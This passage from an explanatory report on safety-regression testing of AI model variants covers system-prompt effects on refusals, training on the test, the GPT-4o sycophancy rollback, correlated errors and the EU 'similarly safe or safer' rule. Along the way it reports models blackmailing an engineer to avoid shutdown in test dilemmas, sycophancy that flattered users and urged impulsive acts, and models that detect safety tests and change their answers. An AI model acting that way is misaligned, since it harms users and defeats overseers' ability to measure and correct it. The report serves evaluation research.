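A second check compares the direction that separates the two groups with the same direction in the original model. It flagged the Gemma model, whose direction had shifted, but not the Llama model. Comparing answers to the 20 harmful requests would have revealed the problem in the Gemma model immediately and given strong grounds to suspect the Llama model. The activation check takes less than a minute, so it is a useful first screen for a large collection of downloaded models, but passing it is not good evidence that a model is safe.

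### The same model with different system prompts

A new system prompt can change a model's behavior as much as fine-tuning can. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave five models 36 questions about protein design, without a system prompt and with each of three different ones. The first prompt described the model as a careful senior researcher, and the second described the user as an accredited scientist. The third told the model to decline anything that might help someone develop a biological weapon, and to refuse when in doubt.

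| Model | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 87.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.4% | 31.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0% | 86.7% |

These figures don't measure safety, because a third of the questions concerned harmless human proteins. Claude Opus 4.7 refused at least 83% of those under every condition. Weidener and colleagues suggest that the Claude models changed little because a filter in Anthropic's service blocked most of the requests, whatever the system prompt. If so, the test mostly compared the service, rather than the model, under four conditions. Amazon's model refused far more only when the prompt told it to, and the prompt's author presumably wanted that difference.

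To find out whether such a prompt makes a model safer, the tester needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Suppose that a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and that with a new prompt it refuses 90% and 20%. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate two possible causes with a method from psychology called signal detection theory. If H is the refusal rate for harmful requests and F the rate for harmless ones, then

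d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 90% becomes 1.28. A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 80% | 90% |
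| Refuses harmless requests | 10% | 20% |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| c | 0.22 | −0.22 |

In this invented case the model has become more cautious but no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. A standard set of harmful prompts would have shown only the improvement from 80% to 90%.

Gupta and Tanwisuth found much the same pattern in 13 real models. The average c was 0.302 with prompts that emphasized refusing and 0.553 with prompts that emphasized answering, and it was lower with the refusal prompts in all 13 models. More detailed instructions also made the models refuse more readily, with no significant effect on d′. The evidence is weaker for the three leading commercial models, which received only 28 to 30 requests each. The automatic labels also matched a person's on only 69% of a sample of 105 answers.

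A prompt can affect safety without mentioning it. In *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, Cao (2026) assigned roles and personality traits to three small open-weight models, such as a helpful pediatrician or someone blunt and honest. Even harmless roles changed which requests the models refused. For Llama 3.2 3B, adding a trait moved the overall refusal rate on harmful requests by 6.4 points on average but changed the verdict on 12.4% of individual requests. Some of those changes may be noise, but many of them don't show up in the totals, as in the earlier worked example.

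One of Cao's remedies shows that steadier behavior isn't always safer. After he trained the Llama model to give the same answers with a trait as without one, the share of changed verdicts fell from 12.4% to 7.8%, but the share of harmful requests it refused also fell, from 71.4% to 68.9%.

The wording of the judge's instructions matters as much as that of the system prompt. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 versions of those instructions. A developer who updates the judge between testing the old prompt and testing the new one could easily mistake the effect of that update for a safety regression.

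### Training on the test

A developer who finds a safety regression will usually try to train it away, and the test cases are convenient examples to train on. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic had a test that placed models in fictional ethical dilemmas, where some misbehaved, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training a model on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its misbehavior on the test to about zero, although giving advice is quite a different task.

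Comparing the model before and after the first kind of training would have shown a real improvement on the test's own prompts, but it would have been wrong to assume that the improvement extended to other situations. Compiler testers have a milder version of this problem, since a compiler that passes Csmith's tests may still fail YARPGen's. Developers therefore need some safety tests that nobody has used for training, and these should differ from the training cases in more than wording.

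## When is matching a reference model evidence of safety?

A developer who finds no safety regression usually wants to conclude that the variant is safe enough to release. The comparison alone can't support that conclusion, because it measures only a difference. The full argument runs as follows:

1. The reference is safe enough for this use.
2. The prompts cover the ways in which the variant could be worse.
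3. The measure detects the difference if the variant is worse.
4. The test found no worsening beyond the non-inferiority margin.
5. Therefore, the variant is safe enough.

Let θ_A and θ_B be the true rates of unsafe answers from the reference and the variant, and let m be the margin. If the test supports θ_B − θ_A ≤ m, then

θ_B ≤ θ_A + m.

If the reference gives unsafe answers 2% of the time and the margin is 1 percentage point, the variant's rate could be as high as 3%. A developer who would not accept 3% needs a smaller margin or a safer reference.

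### How the argument can fail

A reference that is safe for one use may be unsafe for another. Suppose a company has a chatbot for adults and builds a homework helper for ten-year-olds from it. Both models give the same low-calorie meal plan when asked how to lose five kilograms. The plan may be reasonable for an adult but could harm a child, so the homework helper is unsafe even though it matches its reference. The original Llama model that Al Hakim and colleagues tested seldom gave safe answers in Korean, so a variant could match it and still be a poor choice for Korean users.

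The prompts can miss the inputs on which the variant got worse, as they did with the model trained on poisonous fish recipes, which looked safe until a question mentioned the sea. New abilities are even harder to cover. If the new version can send emails and the old one could only write text, ordinary questions won't reveal that the new version forwards confidential files. The old version also provides no baseline for this behavior, because it couldn't send files at all.

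Even with the right prompts, a comparison can mislead if a test is misconfigured or changes between models. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) corrected its model GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier run. It had also updated some of its alignment tests, so it published Astra's results on the new versions. Without those results, nobody could tell whether a gap between Astra and a later model came from the models or from the tests.

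A model may also recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI says that newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a December 2026 item in AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *AI safety*. If a variant does this more often than its reference, a comparison can show an improvement that ordinary users never see.

### A worse model that users preferred

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks it ran before the launch.

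| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers felt that its behavior was slightly off |
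| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new version |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of these checks specifically measured it, and the company had not asked the expert testers to look for it.

The user trial may have counted the fault as an improvement. When training the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes can favor agreeable answers. The trial then used the same kind of rating to compare the new version with the old one. Flattery could therefore raise both the model's reward in training and its score in the trial.

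OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone. Comparing each change separately with the reference can miss such a combination. Similarly, some Linux kernel files compiled with Claude's compiler worked separately but failed together.

OpenAI had good numbers but uneasy testers, and it launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Engineers changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the earlier version that took about 24 hours. Keeping that reference version available limited the damage, even though comparing the update against it had not prevented the launch.

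OpenAI's Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, already had a section on avoiding sycophancy, according to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company (Fortune, 2025). If somebody had measured sycophancy, either a comparison with the old version or a fixed limit could have caught the fault. OpenAI promised to add a sycophancy test to its launch process and to let behavioral problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment.

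### How small losses add up

Safety can decline substantially over a series of versions even if each one compares acceptably with the version before it. For example, a model might comply with 2% of harmful requests, and its developer might let each new version be 1 percentage point worse than the last.

| Version | Compliance | Change from previous version | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|
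| Original | 2% | – | – |
| First successor | 3% | +1 point | +1 point |
| Fifth successor | 7% | +1 point | +5 points |
| Tenth successor | 12% | +1 point | +10 points |

Every release meets the rule, yet the tenth successor complies six times as often as the original. In general, after k versions the rule guarantees only

θ_k ≤ θ_0 + k · m.

If the developer instead compares every version with the original, the limit stays at θ_0 + m no matter how many versions follow. In the example, the second successor, at 4%, would fail the comparison, and the developer would have to repair it before release.

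A strict non-inferiority test slows this drift but doesn't stop it. A version that is truly a full point worse will usually fail, but one that is 0.3 points worse can pass if the test is large enough, and ten such losses add up to 3 points.

A fixed reference has drawbacks too. The developer must keep the old model running, because old scores are of little use once the prompts or the classifier change. The old model is also a poor reference for features it never had. Comparing each release with the previous one still helps identify which release introduced a change, so it makes sense to run both comparisons.

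In OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, Astra did better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, both at handling unsafe requests safely and at avoiding needless refusals, so this comparison is no evidence of drift. But a chain of such comparisons would not show how far the latest model is from any fixed point. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, uses a fixed point for biological and chemical weapons. One of its risk levels covers models that give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. If the baseline moved every year, it would soon include the previous year's AI models, and each new model could add a little help without that help ever counting as meaningful.

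### When the reference makes the same mistakes

Comparing a model with a reference can't reveal a fault that both share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistake, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, the study counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

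| | Helm leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average over all pairs | 60% | 42.3% |
| Expected if models chose wrong answers at random | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and a mistake in the answer key makes two correct models appear to share an error. Differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models agreed more on their errors if they came from the same company, used the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. Goel and colleagues, in concurrent work cited by Kim and colleagues, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

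In one extreme case, two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, which fits with Meta having built one by adding vision to a relative of the other. In another, a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Different company names are therefore weak evidence that two models are independent.

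These questions tested knowledge, not safety, and the models are now old, so the percentages don't directly apply to safety tests of current models. In a safety test with only two verdicts, safe and unsafe, two models that both fail on a prompt agree, so the value of comparing them depends on how often they fail on the same prompts. If a variant gives unsafe answers to 50 of 1,000 prompts and the reference fails on 40 of those 50, the mismatches reveal only ten of the variant's failures.

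A variant made from the reference, such as a quantized or fine-tuned model, is especially likely to share its faults because it starts with the reference's weights and keeps any faults the change didn't remove. Comparing the two is therefore a good way to find faults the change introduced, but it's likely to miss the ones they share.

A model from a different developer is more likely to expose inherited faults, but developers also have different policies. One model may refuse to write violent fiction while another writes it, and neither is at fault. The tester also has less evidence that the reference is safe. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's published account of those models, and that similar practices are common across the industry. An outside model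 is therefore more useful for finding answers that a person should read than for certifying the variant.

Shared errors can affect the judge too. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company to grade the others, counting an answer as right if it matched the judge's own. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it accepted the mistakes they had in common, and its scores were especially inflated for models from its own company. A tester who judges a variant with a closely related model may therefore miss faults that an independent reference would reveal.

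### The EU's rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's AI Act has a rule that comes close to this method. It requires the makers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with biological attacks or a loss of human control over AI. Companies can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. In the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has copied online, the drafters say they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these obligations.

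In that part of the code, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, exempt a company from some of the work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The company judges this separately for each systemic risk. A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment. In the second case, the company must also have found its risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, which enforces these rules.
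- The company knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for the company's own models. For another developer's model, the company can meet the condition by having all the information that a full assessment would need, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The comparison has three conditions as well:

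- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may ignore minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

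The company must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference.

Under the benchmark condition, a high score counts against the new model because these risks generally grow with a model's abilities. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it can rely on that work for Sonnet.

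But comparing abilities doesn't show whether the safeguards still work. Some of the small quantized models that Kadadekar tested kept their quality scores but refused far fewer harmful requests. A model large enough to fall under the code could have the same problem and still meet the benchmark condition. The exemption would then depend on whether the company knew about the lost refusals or should have foreseen them.

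A company whose model qualifies doesn't have to arrange independent outside evaluations before release, give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company also doesn't need to update the report every six months. The company must still explain to the AI Office why both sets of conditions hold.

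The code probably limits drift. A model that skipped part of the full assessment has arguably not completed it, so it could not become the next reference. This isn't explicit in the code, which also allows older models as references without any such assessment. But newer models usually score higher than those older ones, so the benchmark condition limits how much a company can use the older ones as references.

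A reference model can also lose its status, for example after a serious incident gives reasonable grounds to doubt it. The company then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it had skipped. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models on August 2, 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. OpenAI has written the exemption into its own framework. In it, the company commits to deciding every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and lists "similarly safe or safer" status as one reason not to. The framework doesn't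 name a model for which OpenAI has used the exemption.

### Relative tests and absolute limits

Relative tests are attractive partly because they take little work. Samwald and colleagues write that companies "need not duplicate assessments" that still fit the risks, and their exemption puts this into practice.

Relative tests are also sensitive to change, because errors that affect both models equally largely cancel out. In the earlier example, the classifier reported a rate of 3.8% for a model whose true rate was 2%, so a developer using an absolute limit of 3% would wrongly reject the model. A comparison with a reference model would be much less affected by the classifier's errors, provided they were the same on both models.

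A comparison also lets people check whether a model has become worse before they agree on how safe it must be. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that companies still partly set their own criteria for what counts as safe. She proposes a public system for classifying these choices, rather than a relative test, so that regulators can see what each company decided.

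The case for absolute limits is that a severe risk doesn't become acceptable because the previous model posed it too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticizes some company safety frameworks for lacking quantitative thresholds. Samwald and colleagues also support absolute limits, despite their exemption for similar models. For the main systemic risks, they require each company to define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to proceed only if the risks are acceptable.

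OpenAI likewise combines the two approaches. Its framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, and rules out release if the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level. But OpenAI sets that level itself, and it describes its approach to manipulation, and most of its risk levels for loss of control, as exploratory.

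Very rare failures are difficult to measure by either method. By the rule of three, showing that a model fails less than once in a million prompts would take about 3 million independent prompts without a single failure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from one failure per million to two, testers would need roughly 24 million prompts for each model. OpenAI's risk levels avoid some of this difficulty because they describe what a model can do, such as helping a novice create a known biological threat. If thorough testing shows that a model lacks the ability, testers don't have to estimate how often the model would use it.
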